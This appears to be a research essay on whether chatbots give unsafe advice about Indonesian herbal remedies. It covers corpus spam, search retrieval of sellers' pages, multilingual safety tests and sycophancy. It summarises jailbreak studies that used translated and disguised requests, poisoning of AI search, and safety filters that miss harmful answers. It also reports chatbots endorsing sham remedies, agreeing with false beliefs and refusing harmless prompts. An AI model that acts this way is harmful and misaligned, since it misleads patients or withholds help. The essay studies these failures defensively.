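| Local guidance or tradition | Differs from English but fits Indonesian practice | Subjects on which countries differ | Marking answers against local guidelines |

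Comparing languages with different amounts of text should help to separate the effects of spam from those of a lack of text. If spam is the main cause, models should endorse sham remedies more often in Indonesian than in Yoruba, which has far less commercial text. If the main cause is too little text, models should do worse in Yoruba on nearly everything.

Spam and a lack of text can also combine, since advertisements affect a model's answers most when the corpus contains little accurate health text. Adding accurate pages could then correct the answers even if every advertisement stayed in the corpus.

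### An example with 200 paired questions

Suppose researchers write 200 questions about unproven remedies and ask a model each one in Indonesian and in English. Half concern remedies that sellers advertise heavily in Indonesian, and half concern similar remedies with little advertising. Pharmacists sort the bad answers into endorsements, which recommend the remedy, and omissions, which don't recommend it but leave out something important, such as the advice to keep taking metformin. The invented results below include three possible outcomes for Indonesian:

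| Result | Endorsements | Omissions | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 6 | 14 | 90% |
| Indonesian, with more endorsements | 26 | 14 | 80% |
| Indonesian, with more omissions | 6 | 34 | 80% |
| Indonesian, with more of both | 16 | 24 | 80% |

Accuracy falls by 10 points in every case. If only omissions increased, that would suggest too little text or weak transfer, and make spam less likely to be the main cause. An increase in both omissions and false claims would suggest either several causes or a model that is generally weaker in Indonesian.

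Extra endorsements would fit the spam explanation, but the researchers would still need to check which remedies the model endorsed. If 22 of the 26 extra endorsements were for heavily advertised remedies, spam would be a good explanation. If 13 were for heavily advertised remedies and 13 for others, the model might just say yes more readily in Indonesian. If most were for ginger and turmeric rather than branded capsules, tradition would be a more likely explanation.

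The paired design also helps rule out chance. Suppose the model endorsed 4 remedies in both languages, 22 only in Indonesian and 2 only in English. If the model were equally likely to endorse remedies in either language, a split at least as uneven as 22 to 2 would happen about once in 28,000 tests. A split of 8 to 4 would be unconvincing, because one at least that uneven would happen by chance 39% of the time.

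A test of diabetes advice for Ramadan shows why the sorting is worthwhile. *AI Chatbots as a source of Ramadan medication management advice* reports almost the same share of fully correct answers in English (77%) and Arabic (78%). In English, another 21 answers were partly correct and 11 were harmful or contradicted the guideline. In Arabic, 12 were partly correct and 19 were harmful or contradicted the guideline. The difference in safety was not statistically significant (p = 0.064), and giving harmful advice about doses is a different error from endorsing a herb. Still, the accuracy scores alone did not show that the errors might be more dangerous in Arabic.

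Some answers, such as a sales pitch that never mentions metformin, would belong in both groups. The pharmacists should record both faults, because leaving out a warning can help a seller as much as making a false claim.

### No direct test for Indonesian remedies

No published study seems to have tested whether advertisements for Indonesian remedies in a web corpus affect the advice of a model trained on it. There is evidence about individual steps in this process, including from the experiments that planted false text, but much of it comes from other languages. The claim that herbal spam has skewed Indonesian health answers is therefore plausible but untested.

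The closest Indonesian test is *IndoSafety* (2025), which measures model safety in Indonesian languages. One of its scoring questions is whether an answer gives false or misleading information about traditional practices in Indonesia. This could catch an exaggerated claim about jamu, but it would not show whether the model had learned the claim from an advertisement, a sincere believer or no identifiable source.

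Jia and colleagues' method would be a practical way to start. Researchers could choose 50 claims about Indonesian remedies, estimate each claim's support share in an Indonesian corpus, and ask a model trained on that corpus about the claims in both Indonesian and English. BLOOM, which was trained on ROOTS, is one candidate, though it is now old. If the model endorsed the claims with the highest support shares when asked in Indonesian but rejected them in English, spam would become a much stronger explanation. If its endorsements were unrelated to the support shares, spam would be a considerably weaker explanation.

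## Deployed chatbots that draw on live web pages

An Indonesian sales page can also affect a chatbot's answers through a live web search. In a 2026 study of stem cell questions in English, nearly a quarter of the links that six chatbots gave led to businesses selling treatments. Nobody seems to have done a similar study in Indonesian.

### From the question to the answer

Products differ, and companies keep many details private. When the patient in Surabaya asks whether a leaf capsule can replace metformin, a chatbot with web search generally goes through these steps:

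| Step | How spam can enter | What could keep it out |
|---|---|---|
| The model decides whether to search | Live pages matter only if it does | Answering common questions without a search |
| It writes a query | The query repeats the seller's own phrases | A second query in neutral terms or in English |
| A search engine ranks the pages | Sellers write pages to rank well | Blocked sites, or a list of approved ones |
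| The system picks passages | The sales pitch matches the question closely | Scoring the site as well as the match |
| The model writes the answer and adds links | It repeats the seller's claim | Checking the answer against medical guidelines |

The language of a query strongly affects which pages a chatbot finds. The Indonesian query *kapsul herbal pengganti metformin* ("herbal capsule metformin substitute") resembles what a seller would write on a page. An English query about herbal supplements and metformin is more likely to find medical reviews, but probably nothing about the seller's capsule.

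In *Sources of Truth*, Nguyen, Noorily and colleagues (2026) sent mental health questions in seven languages to models through their APIs and measured how often the models searched the web. Perplexity's Sonar always searches. Google's gemini-3.5-flash searched for about 88% of requests and OpenAI's gpt-5.4-mini for 50%.

Half of the requests ended with an instruction to list sources, which greatly affected how often gpt-5.4-mini searched the web. Without that instruction, it searched in response to 19% of the English requests, and the published percentages imply that it did so for only 4 of the 90 requests in other languages. These rates are not directly comparable because the English questions covered more subjects. The free version of ChatGPT gave links in over 85% of its answers, so it evidently searches far more often than this small model.

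Google's ordinary search ranks health pages from universities and governments above commercial ones, but its AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries above the results, often use other pages. In *Does the Citation Matter?*, Agnoli, Barna and colleagues (2026) sent Google 3,611 health questions in English in September 2026 and got an overview for 96% of them. The overviews cited only 44% of the pages in the top five ordinary results and relied more on commercial publishers such as WebMD and Healthline. The pages they cited also did worse on four of six standard credibility criteria. This suggests that rules protecting the ordinary results may not protect the summaries above them, but it is not evidence of spam, because WebMD is very different from a shop selling capsules.

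The system then picks the passages that best match the question. It may pick a seller's page that answers the exact question over a hospital's page about metformin that never mentions the capsule. Matching can also bring up irrelevant pages. Nguyen and colleagues found that a question about anxiety drugs retrieved Wikipedia's article on mayonnaise alongside a dozen links to the Mayo Clinic, a US hospital group. They saw no misleading health pages retrieved this way, but they warn that someone could set up pages with names similar to those of trusted sites.

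Sellers don't need to dominate the search results to reach the model. If they wrote a share *p* of the suitable passages and the system picked *k* passages at random, then

chance of at least one sales passage = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

If a chatbot picks eight passages at random, the chance that sellers wrote at least one of them is 57% when a tenth of the available passages are theirs and 94% when three-tenths are. Real systems don't pick at random, and a good model may ignore a sales passage or warn against it.

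### Links that don't support the answer

A linked page may not support the sentence that cites it. Agnoli and colleagues used a program to compare the overviews' statements with the pages they cited. After correcting for the program's errors, they estimated that the pages supported 57% of the cited statements. Of all statements, 21% were factual claims with no link. One overview told a parent to keep a child awake after a bump on the head, but that advice wasn't on any of the pages it cited.

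Answers that match their sources more closely are not necessarily better. Agnoli and colleagues also scored the overviews against criteria that doctors had written, and found that accuracy was unrelated to how well the cited pages supported the statements. An overview could copy a capsule seller's false claims word for word and still be fully supported by the page it cites.

The overviews earned 38% of the available points, scoring 22% for completeness and 54% for accuracy. Where the doctors had listed a specific inaccurate or harmful claim to avoid, 22% of the overviews made it. GPT-4.1 graded the overviews. In a sample of 3,000 examples, it agreed with doctors slightly more often than they agreed with each other.

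### Clinics' pages in answers about stem cells

Many private clinics sell stem cell treatments that lack good evidence, and their websites have been a problem for AI search for some time. The Niche's *Google AI overviews on stem cells are a bust so far* (2024), which gives one blogger's impression from a few searches, said that Google's summaries on the subject used such clinics as sources more often than not.

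Simon Fraser University's *New study warns of dangers behind AI chatbots and 'concerning' health advice* (2026) describes a much larger test, led by the health researcher Jeremy Snyder. The researchers asked six chatbots about stem cells for Alzheimer's disease, autism and cerebral palsy. The questions the university quotes, such as "Can stem cells help with cerebral palsy?", are in English. The team ran 540 queries across London, Montreal, New York, Paris and Toronto, and the answers contained 5,025 links. Of these, 49.1% went to research institutions, 23.4% to for-profit businesses selling treatments, 11.9% to news media, 9.7% to community organisations, and 3.7% to government and other public bodies.

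The share of links to for-profit medical businesses varied enormously between chatbots:

| Chatbot | Share of links to for-profit medical businesses |
|---|---|
| Llama (Meta) | 53% |
| Gemini | 28% |
| ChatGPT | 24% |
| DeepSeek | 8% |
| Claude | 4% |
| Grok | 0.8% |

All six companies' systems search much the same web, so the amount of marketing online can't explain a range from under 1% to over half. The way each system searches and chooses sources must matter a great deal. This is encouraging, because a company can change its own system much more easily than it can clean up the web.

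About 17% of the for-profit links, or roughly 200, went to clinics that don't sell stem cells but offer applied behaviour analysis, an autism therapy that none of the questions mentioned. The researchers believe these clinics wrote pages about stem cells purely to appear in related searches. If so, search spam is reaching chatbot answers. Without the links to these clinics, the for-profit share of all links falls from 23.4% to about 19%.

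The study is strong evidence that sellers' pages get into medical answers, but weaker evidence that they change the advice. A chatbot could link to a clinic while warning that its treatment is unproven, and Agnoli and colleagues found that a cited page often doesn't support the sentence beside it. To measure the effect on advice, researchers could ask the same questions with the sellers' sites blocked and see whether the answers become more cautious.

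An older comparison, *Using A Google Web Search Analysis to Assess the Utility of ChatGPT*, found that ChatGPT's answers about stem cells drew mostly on academic and government sources, while Google's drew on a wider mix, including commercial sites and social media. ChatGPT may have started citing more clinics because it now searches the web, but the two studies used different questions and methods.

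### The BMJ Open test of five chatbots

Another 2026 study, *Generative artificial intelligence-driven chatbots and medical misinformation*, provides little information about live web pages, although news reports often cite it as evidence that chatbots give bad health advice. In February 2025, Tiller and colleagues put 50 questions about cancer, vaccines, stem cells, nutrition and athletic performance to each of five chatbots. Two experts per subject rated 30% of the 250 answers somewhat problematic and 19.6% highly problematic. An answer was problematic if it could plausibly lead someone to an ineffective treatment, or to harm if they followed it without professional guidance.

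BMJ Group's *Half of answers to evidence based questions “somewhat” or “highly” problematic* acknowledges that the researchers worded the questions to push the chatbots towards bad advice, so the figure of almost half is probably higher than it would be for ordinary questions. It also reports that 40 of the 49 highly problematic answers came from open-ended questions, which typically asked for a list. Asking for a list of treatments may encourage a chatbot to include some that don't work.

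Some of the answers favoured remedies in ways that would benefit sellers. HealthDay (2026) reports that when the researchers asked about alternatives to chemotherapy, chatbots often said that these were unproven but still suggested acupuncture, herbal remedies and special diets. Some directed people to clinics that offered them. The chatbots did worst on nutrition and athletic performance, where companies sell many supplements, and best on vaccines and cancer. Marketing could explain that pattern, but so could the larger amount of clear official guidance on vaccines and cancer.

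It is unclear how many of the answers, if any, used a web search. Futurism's *AI Chatbots Telling Cancer Patients to Try Useless Woo-Woo Treatments* reports that the researchers tested the free versions, and BMJ Group quotes them as saying that chatbots do not access real-time data by default. The references were often incomplete and sometimes invented, which also suggests that many came from the models' memory. But several of these products could already search the web in early 2025, so the study can't show whether the bad advice came from live pages or from training.

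### Which sources people get in other languages

The best evidence on languages other than English comes from the main part of Nguyen and colleagues' study. In June and July 2026, volunteers put questions to the free versions of ChatGPT, Perplexity and Google's AI Overviews and recorded every link. They asked 20 questions in English and three of these in Spanish, Japanese, Ukrainian, Hindi, Nepali and Twi, but not in Indonesian.

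On the three shared questions, answers in English averaged 12.3 links, compared with 9.2 in the other languages. ChatGPT's average fell from 17.5 in English to 4.3 in Twi, and a third of its Twi answers had no links. Of Google's overviews in Hindi, 30% had no links. Perplexity averaged between 8.6 and 10.2 links in every language.

The links often led to foreign or English pages:

| Language of the question | Links to the national domain of a country where people speak it | Links to those or other pages in the language |
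|---|---|---|
| Japanese | 77.3% | 78.4% |
| Spanish | 11.3% | 46.2% |
| Ukrainian | 31.1% | 42.6% |
| Twi | 2.5% | 37.6% |
| Hindi | 11.8% | 35.9% |
| Nepali | 3.9% | 24.9% |

Nguyen and colleagues think these differences mostly reflect how much official material exists in each language. Japan has many health institutions with their own websites, while much of the Spanish material consists of translated pages on US government sites. Indonesia has a health ministry and a drug regulator that publish online, so chatbots may do better in Indonesian than in Nepali, though this is a guess.

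The figures probably miss some local pages because the researchers identified a page's language from its address, using signs such as a country's domain or a language code. An Indonesian herbal shop's page with a plain .com address would not count as Indonesian. The volunteers were all in the United States, which may have affected the results they saw.

The study provides even less evidence about sellers in these languages. The three translated questions were about how doctors diagnose depression, where to find help with suicidal thoughts and which sources to trust, topics that few sellers would compete for. Nguyen and colleagues reported the types of source only for English, where commercial health sites supplied 23% of all links but 34% of those in answers about medication. A question about replacing metformin is more like the medication questions, so it may well attract more commercial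 pages than the three translated questions.

### Whether spam does better where good pages are scarce

A spam page should have less competition in a language with few good health pages. Researchers use the term "data void" for a subject on which a search finds little reliable material. Some evidence that data voids matter comes from politics. Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, studied why chatbots sometimes refer to Kremlin-linked disinformation sites. In a small analysis, they found little evidence that Russian operators had manipulated the chatbots by flooding the web, and they attributed the references to gaps in the available information.

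A seller can also create a claim that no other page discusses. OECD's *AI Chatbots Manipulated to Spread Misinformation via Simple Online Tricks* (2026) records a case in which researchers got ChatGPT and Google's AI to repeat false content they had published online, including false health content. *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content* (2026) reports that people are already manipulating AI search through pages that users can edit or comment on. A seller could easily use these methods to spread false claims about a new capsule brand in any language.

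Chatbots can link to sellers even when good material is plentiful. English has plenty of good material about stem cells, and research institutions supplied half of the links in the Simon Fraser study, but sellers still supplied nearly a quarter. The flagship models that did well on bone disease in Chinese had web search on, which is some evidence that search can work well outside English. However, Chinese has many medical sources, and the disease is probably not a major market for herbal sellers.

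The idea is therefore plausible for Indonesian remedies but untested. Researchers could test it cheaply by repeating the Simon Fraser study with Indonesian questions about diabetes, gout and stamina products. They should use an Indonesian internet connection and also ask each question in English, to see whether the share of sellers' links is higher in Indonesian.

### Why outsiders can't measure the harm

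Such a study would measure what chatbots tell researchers, not what happens to patients. The number of people harmed is roughly

people who ask × share who get bad advice × share who follow it × share of those who come to harm

Researchers can estimate the share of users who get bad advice by asking the chatbots questions themselves. They know very little beyond that, because the companies hold the records of users' conversations.

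*The Invisible Risks of AI-Generated Health Information* (DeVerna, Yan and colleagues, 2026) describes a 60-year-old man who wanted to remove chloride from his diet. After consulting ChatGPT, he replaced table salt with sodium bromide and went to hospital with paranoia and hallucinations from bromide poisoning. His doctors learned about the chatbot only days into his treatment and could not retrieve the conversation, so they never found out exactly what ChatGPT had told him.

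Public reporting systems collect drug side effects and may reveal patterns that no single doctor could see. DeVerna and colleagues point out that chatbot advice has no equivalent. If the patient in Surabaya stopped taking metformin and arrived at a hospital with very high blood sugar, the record would probably mention the missed tablets but not the chatbot. The patient might not suspect the chatbot's answer either, since it had sounded confident.

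DeVerna and colleagues want users to have a right to their own health conversations, a reporting system for harmful answers, and access for independent researchers that covers every language a product serves. Researcher access matters most for Indonesian, because a company could publish good overall figures drawn mainly from English conversations. The Virginia Division of Legislative Services' *2026 AI Chatbots Report* (2026) draws a similar lesson from social media, where a lack of public data delayed action on harms.

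Even with full records, researchers would need to know what people would have used instead of the chatbot. benmtappin (2026) argues in *Are AI Chatbots Harmful or Beneficial?* that the harm from a chatbot depends on this alternative. A chatbot that repeats the seller's claim half the time could still be an improvement for a patient who would otherwise have used a search engine and clicked on the seller's page, but it would be much worse for one who would have asked a pharmacist.

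### Restricting the sources

DeVerna and colleagues also propose that chatbots and AI search summaries should answer health questions only from sources that professional medical societies have vetted. Some evidence from outside medicine suggests that curated sources help. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) reports that language models checked facts poorly on their own but did much better with a database of checked claims.

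The cost depends on how many questions the approved sources can answer. In an invented example, researchers ask 100 questions in each language:

| Language and sources | Good answers | Bad answers | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| English, whole web | 90 | 10 | 0 |
| English, approved sites only | 85 | 1 | 14 |
| Indonesian, whole web | 80 | 20 | 0 |
| Indonesian, approved sites only | 50 | 2 | 48 |

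In English, the restriction prevents 9 bad answers and loses 5 good ones, so it is worthwhile unless bad answers do very little harm. In Indonesian, it prevents 18 bad answers but loses 30 good ones, so it is worthwhile only if a bad answer does at least 1.7 times as much harm as a good one does good. That may be true of advice about stopping metformin, but probably not of advice about a mild cold. People who get no answer may also go straight to the sellers' pages.

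Developers could reduce this loss by allowing approved sources in other languages. The model could read an English guideline on diabetes and answer in Indonesian, although it would need Indonesian sources for matters that differ by country, such as which drugs are available. Approved sources can also help without mentioning the capsule, since any sound guide to metformin should support the most important advice, which is not to stop taking it without talking to a doctor. The chatbot could also check BPOM's registrations and recall notices for the capsule, and tell the patient if it finds no good evidence that the product works.

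## Whether safety training holds in other languages

Developers can restrict which pages a chatbot reads, and they also train the model to refuse harmful requests. This training works less well in many languages than in English, especially for small models and for languages with little training text. Refusal tests are a poor guide to how a model answers questions about herbal remedies, though, because asking whether a capsule cures diabetes is a harmless request.

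### How models learn to refuse

A newly pretrained model will continue almost any text, including a request for help with a crime. In post-training, developers train it on harmful requests paired with good answers, usually short refusals. They also have people or another model compare pairs of answers, then adjust the model to produce the preferred kind more often. Testers look for requests that still get through, and developers add those to the next round of training. Many companies also run a separate filter, often a smaller model, that blocks any user request or chatbot answer that looks harmful.

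Most safety training examples are in English. In *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages*, Lemofouet, Uzor and colleagues (2026) reviewed 50 studies and concluded that the usual methods depend on large sets of labelled examples and human feedback, which most languages lack.

A refusal learned in English should transfer to Indonesian if the model represents the same request similarly in both languages. One study in the review found that models use a similar internal signal for refusal in different languages, which suggests that much could transfer. But another found that safety training mainly helps in languages that were common in the pretraining text. Both findings could be right if the signal works only when the model understands the request well. In that case, refusals should be more reliable in Indonesian than in Yoruba.

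Models that understand a language poorly can also do less harm in it. The second of those studies found that models follow instructions less reliably in languages with less text, so some "unsafe" answers in the smallest languages may be too garbled to help anyone.

### Early tests of GPT-4

In the best-known study, from 2023, Yong, Menghini and Bach machine-translated harmful English requests into lower-resource languages and sent them to GPT-4. According to Lemofouet and colleagues, the requests succeeded 79% of the time, compared with under 15% in high-resource languages. The 79% counts a request as successful if it worked in at least one of several lower-resource languages, so the rate in any single language was lower. A separate 2024 study found that harmful content was about three times as likely in lower-resource languages as in high-resource ones.

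XSafety, an early multilingual benchmark, has 28,000 test items covering 14 kinds of safety problem in 10 languages, which do not include Indonesian. According to the summary in *AlbanianLLMSafety* (Zaghouani, Aldous and Fejzullaj, 2026), all four models tested gave significantly more unsafe answers in other languages than in English.

These studies are good evidence that early chatbots were less safe outside English. They don't show how large the gap is now, because developers have since replaced the models.

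### What IndicSafe's 12.8% means

*IndicSafe* (Pattnayak and Chowdhuri, 2026) tested ten models in 12 South Asian languages, including Hindi, Bangla and Urdu. Researchers wrote 500 prompts in English, 125 of them clearly harmless, and native speakers translated them. GPT-4o labelled each of the 60,000 answers as safe, unsafe, a refusal or ambiguous.

For each model and prompt, Pattnayak and Chowdhuri checked whether the answers in all 12 languages got the same label, and found that they did only 12.8% of the time. They describe this as safety judgments diverging in nearly 90% of cases, which makes the models sound more erratic than they probably are, because a single different label counts as disagreement. If each answer independently had an 84% chance of getting the model's usual label for that prompt, all 12 would match only about 12% of the time.

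Some of the disagreement must also come from the labelling. GPT-4o's instructions included a separate label for refusals but also listed "an appropriate refusal" under safe answers, so the same refusal could get either label. GPT-4o's agreement with human annotators was reasonable but far from perfect (a kappa of 0.64). If it mislabelled one answer in ten at random, even a perfectly consistent model would get 12 matching labels only 28% of the time.

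The models also had to stop after 200 tokens. Some languages need more tokens per word than others, so answers in those languages would be cut off after fewer words. One published example is an unfinished Kannada answer that GPT-4o labelled ambiguous.

A looser measure of consistency gives much higher figures, and the differences between models are large:

| Model | Unsafe answers | Refusals | Consistency across languages |
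|---|---|---|---|
| Grok-3 | 1.0% | 12.4% | 84.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 2.6% | 27.1% | 77.1% |
| Llama 4 | 5.3% | 12.2% | 79.7% |
| GPT-4o Mini | 20.7% | 16.1% | 74.5% |
| Mistral 7B | 45.5% | 35.3% | 58.0% |
| Qwen1.5 7B | 49.5% | 16.0% | 63.8% |

Mistral 7B refused more often than any other model and still gave unsafe answers almost half the time, so it was evidently refusing many prompts it should have answered. In Punjabi, it refused 61.6% of harmless prompts. Qwen1.5 refused 33.6% of them in Hindi, and even Llama 4 refused 23.2% in Telugu. These rates are among the highest, and in 110 of the 120 combinations of model and language, the refusal rate for harmless prompts was 21.6% or lower.

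Excessive refusal is also a problem for health advice, because a patient whose chatbot refuses to discuss the capsule isn't told to keep taking metformin.

Of the 500 prompts, 45 concerned health misinformation, including traditional "remedies" for serious illnesses. Pattnayak and Chowdhuri mention health among the categories with many unsafe answers. But the overall rates also cover caste insults, religious hatred and political rumours, so they are weak evidence of how the models handled remedies.

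### Disguised requests in English, Spanish and Hindi

Joshi, Mehta and colleagues (2026), in *Differences in Safety Risks Across Languages in Health-Relevant Queries*, took 1,000 harmful English requests from a public dataset and translated them into Spanish and Hindi. They disguised each request in two ways and sent the resulting 6,000 prompts to GPT-4 in April 2024. Human coders then judged the answers. Undisguised requests succeeded less than 5% of the time in every language, but most of the disguised ones worked:

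| Language | Complied | Refused | Unclear, confused or no answer | Complied, leaving out unclear cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 66.6% | 29.8% | 3.6% | 69% |
| Spanish | 60.0% | 23.6% | 16.5% | 72% |
| Hindi | 83.0% | 11.6% | 5.5% | 88% |

Joshi and colleagues conclude that the risk was lowest in Spanish, but Spanish looks safer only because many of the Spanish answers were unclear. GPT-4 refused less often in Spanish than in English. The higher rate in Hindi is more convincing, though the researchers used Latin letters for Hindi throughout, and the rate might be different in the usual script.

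Although the study is about health, 733 of the 1,000 requests concerned violence, and the rest concerned self-harm and drug abuse. None of these categories covers sham remedies. Patients with diabetes also have no reason to disguise their questions, so the rate of under 5% for plain requests is closer to what they would experience.

Newer models can be much harder to misuse, at least in English. In November 2025, Modi, Alex and colleagues, in *Cross-Sectional Evaluation of Medical Disinformation Safeguards in Consumer-Facing Large Language Model Platforms*, asked six chatbots to write false health claims, such as that alkaline diets cure cancer. They used 30 direct requests and 60 indirect ones:

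| Chatbot | Direct requests that produced disinformation | Indirect requests that produced disinformation |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT (GPT-5.1) | 0 of 30 | 0 of 60 |
| Claude (Sonnet 4.5) | 0 of 30 | 0 of 60 |
| Gemini (3.0 Pro) | 0 of 30 | 58 of 60 |
| Copilot (GPT-5) | 14 of 30 | 46 of 60 |
| Grok (Grok 4) | 19 of 30 | 35 of 60 |
| Meta AI (Llama 4) | 14 of 30 | 52 of 60 |

In 2023, GPT-4 produced disinformation in ChatGPT when asked directly, so OpenAI's safeguards seem to have improved. The other four chatbots show that safety training can fail badly even in English. Researchers would therefore need to test the same requests in English before attributing a high failure rate in Indonesian to the language.

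The newest chatbots in the multilingual tests described here are from 2025. Today's models may well do better, but good English results alone can't show that they do.

### Tests in Indonesian, Javanese and Sundanese

*IndoSafety* provides the most detailed results for Indonesia. Its makers wrote or adapted 2,514 prompts in formal Indonesian, then translated 500 of them into colloquial Indonesian, Javanese, Sundanese and Minangkabau. Native speakers checked the translations, and GPT-4o judged the models' answers. The share of unsafe answers for five of the ten models was:

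| Model | Formal Indonesian | Colloquial Indonesian | Javanese | Sundanese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 4.4% | 4.8% | – | – |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 7.2% | 9.4% | 12.0% | 13.6% |
| GPT-4o | 9.2% | 10.0% | 11.0% | 11.6% |
| SahabatAI 9B | 13.6% | 19.8% | 26.6% | 34.8% |
| Sailor2 8B | 40.2% | 32.8% | 39.2% | 35.6% |

A model built for a region's languages can still be unsafe in them. In *IndoSafety*, SahabatAI, which was built for Indonesia, gave unsafe answers far more often in Sundanese than in formal Indonesian. Sailor2, built for Southeast Asia, was the least safe model overall. GPT-4o and Claude 3 Haiku were only slightly less safe in colloquial Indonesian, which is how many patients would probably write, than in formal Indonesian. *IndoSafety* gives no English results for the same prompts, so it can't show how much less safe these models are in Indonesian than in English. The models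 are also all fairly old by now.

Misinformation was one of the weakest areas. Sailor2 gave unsafe answers to over half of the misinformation prompts, and the other models did so for between 20% and 40%.

*IndoSafety* also reports more unsafe answers to questions than to commands, but for Sailor2 this is because 413 of the 500 prompts were questions. Sailor2 gave unsafe answers to about 40% of each type, so its results do not suggest that patients' questions are especially risky. The reported figures, 27–33% for questions and 6–8% for commands, must be shares of all its answers, because separate rates for each type could not produce its overall rate of 40.2% in formal Indonesian.

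### When the question is harmless and the answer is dangerous

Refusal training teaches a model to recognise bad requests, but the patient in Surabaya is asking a sensible question that the chatbot should answer. Any harm would come from the answer, which is safe only if the model has learned that the capsule is no substitute for metformin and includes this in its reply.

Lemofouet and colleagues describe a 2025 study in which OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-20b, working in Hausa, presented toxic local products as safe for people. A model can make that mistake without breaking any rule about refusing requests, because it only needs to be wrong about the product.

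A filter that checks the answer could in principle catch such a mistake. In *SEA-SafeguardBench*, Tasawong, Ngui and colleagues (2025) tested filters in English and seven languages used in Southeast Asia, including Indonesian. They scored each filter out of 100 on how well it separated harmful from harmless text. On average, filters scored 5 to 6 points lower in these languages than in English. On general prompts, Qwen3Guard fell from 94.1 in English to 90.6, and OpenAI's moderation service fell from 88.0 to 78.3. Tamil and Burmese were the hardest languages, so the loss in Indonesian is probably smaller than average.

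The result most relevant to remedies is that LlamaGuard-3 8B, one of the better filters, misjudged over 99% of cases in which a harmless prompt had a harmful answer, often by accepting both. Hiding the prompt from the filter while it judged the answer made little difference.

That figure probably exaggerates the problem. Annotators marked some prompts and answers as "sensitive", meaning neither clearly safe nor clearly harmful. Tasawong and colleagues counted sensitive prompts as safe and sensitive answers as harmful, so a debatable question with a debatable answer became a harmless prompt with a harmful answer. A filter that accepted both would not have made an obvious mistake. The finding still suggests that filters give too little weight to the answer when the question looks innocent, but it is not good evidence that they would miss 99% of dangerous remedy advice.

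A filter would probably allow a polite recommendation of the capsule unless the filter had the medical knowledge that the chatbot lacked. The toxicity ratings that some developers use on training text would probably allow it too.

### Agreeing with a user's false belief

Patients often reveal the answer they hope to hear, as in "This capsule can replace my metformin, right?" Researchers call a chatbot's tendency to agree in such cases sycophancy. Sycophancy is closer to the remedy problem than to a failure to refuse, because the chatbot should disagree politely and explain why. In Jia and colleagues' study of disputed English health claims, models supported three times as many claims when the question assumed the claim was true.

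Shah, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophancy as a Multilingual Alignment Failure*, tested six open-weight models in 38 languages. They wrote prompts in which a user expresses an opinion on one of 33 topics, including treatment choices, mental health treatment and diet. Each prompt came with two fixed replies, one that agreed with the user and one that disagreed or refused. The models wrote nothing. Instead, the researchers calculated how likely each model was to produce each reply:

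score = sum of the log-probabilities of the reply's tokens ÷ number of tokens

They counted the model as sycophantic if the agreeing reply had the higher score. Dividing by the number of tokens keeps a long reply from losing simply because it is long. The rates were:

| Model | 19 high-resource languages | 14 lower-resource languages | 5 languages with the least data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 24.1% | 31.5% | 35.2% |
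| Qwen 2.5 7B | 26.3% | 42.5% | 45.2% |
| Aya Expanse 8B | 37.3% | 46.6% | 55.3% |
| Mistral 7B | 28.0% | 52.8% | 57.2% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 26.0% | 26.9% | 39.2% |
| Sarvam-M | 20.5% | 19.5% | 56.8% |

Indonesian is in the high-resource group, along with Spanish and Chinese. The models preferred the agreeing reply 20% to 37% of the time in that group, so the problem is not confined to languages with little text. Sarvam-M, a model designed for Indian languages, did as well in the lower-resource group, which is mostly Indian languages, as in the high-resource group. It did far worse in the last group, which includes Khmer, Lao and Burmese. The right training data therefore seems to help a great deal.

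The rates in the last two columns are harder to interpret. A model that picked replies at random would score 50%, so Mistral's 52.8% may mean that it could hardly tell the replies apart, rather than that it favored agreeing with the user. Several models exceeded 70% on the most safety-critical topics in languages such as Khmer and Lao, which random choice can't explain. But those rates may partly reflect wording, because the agreeing replies in the published examples repeat many of the user's words, and repeated words are easier for a model to predict.

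Shah and colleagues also found that the gap between the first and last groups was about as large for dangerous topics as for harmless ones, so safety training apparently gave little extra protection on the dangerous ones. However, many of the topics, such as art or workplace culture, are matters of opinion, where agreeing with the user isn't an error. The published averages also don't separate treatment choices from other topics, or Indonesian from other high-resource languages.

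Sycophancy rates were higher in languages where the model splits words into many tokens. Shah and colleagues treat this splitting as a cause of sycophancy, but those languages also tend to have less training text, so the correlation alone can't show which factor is responsible. Languages written in the Latin alphabet had lower rates than the amount of training text alone would predict, which is mildly encouraging for Indonesian.

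*Safer in Translation?* (2025) tested a situation closer to a patient's by asking models, in five Indic languages, health questions that contain a false assumption. Its results fit the earlier finding that safety declines outside English and varies between model families.

Sycophancy could produce bad advice about the capsule even if a model had never seen a single advertisement for it. Researchers could separate the two explanations by asking each question in a neutral form and a leading form. In this invented example, the numbers are endorsements per 100 questions about remedies:

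| Wording | English | Indonesian, if spam is the main cause | Indonesian, if sycophancy is the main cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Can this capsule replace metformin?" | 5 | 15 | 6 |
| "This capsule can replace metformin, right?" | 12 | 22 | 30 |

If the model learned from spam that such capsules work, it should endorse them more often in Indonesian however the question is worded. If it mainly agrees more readily in Indonesian, most of the gap between languages should appear with the leading questions. Real results might well show both effects.

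### Adding safety examples in the language

The most direct fix is to train a model on safety examples in the user's own language. *IndoSafety* tried this on Sailor2, the least safe of the ten models it evaluated, using 2,014 harmful prompts in formal Indonesian paired with safe answers written by GPT-4o. Unsafe answers fell from 201 to 35 out of 500 in formal Indonesian. They also fell from 196 to 45 in Javanese and from 178 to 45 in Sundanese, although the training examples included neither language.

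The improvement in formal Indonesian was very uneven:

| Kind of prompt | Prompts | Unsafe answers before | Unsafe answers after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious uses | 125 | 39 | 1 |
| Private or sensitive information | 86 | 36 | 0 |
| Discrimination and hate | 74 | 16 | 0 |
| Indonesian religion, culture and politics | 123 | 57 | 11 |
| Harms from relying on a chatbot | 38 | 20 | 8 |
| Misinformation | 54 | 33 | 15 |

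Training almost eliminated unsafe answers about malicious uses, but the model still gave unsafe answers to 28% of the misinformation prompts. A likely reason is that 2,014 examples are enough to teach a model the general habit of refusing, but can't cover many of the facts it needs to correct false beliefs. These results are the best available evidence that safety training in Indonesian would only partly solve the remedy problem.

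After safety training, the model's scores on six Indonesian tests of knowledge and reasoning fell only slightly, by at most 0.9 points. But *IndoSafety* did not test whether the model had started to refuse harmless questions, which is the most obvious risk of training on refusals.

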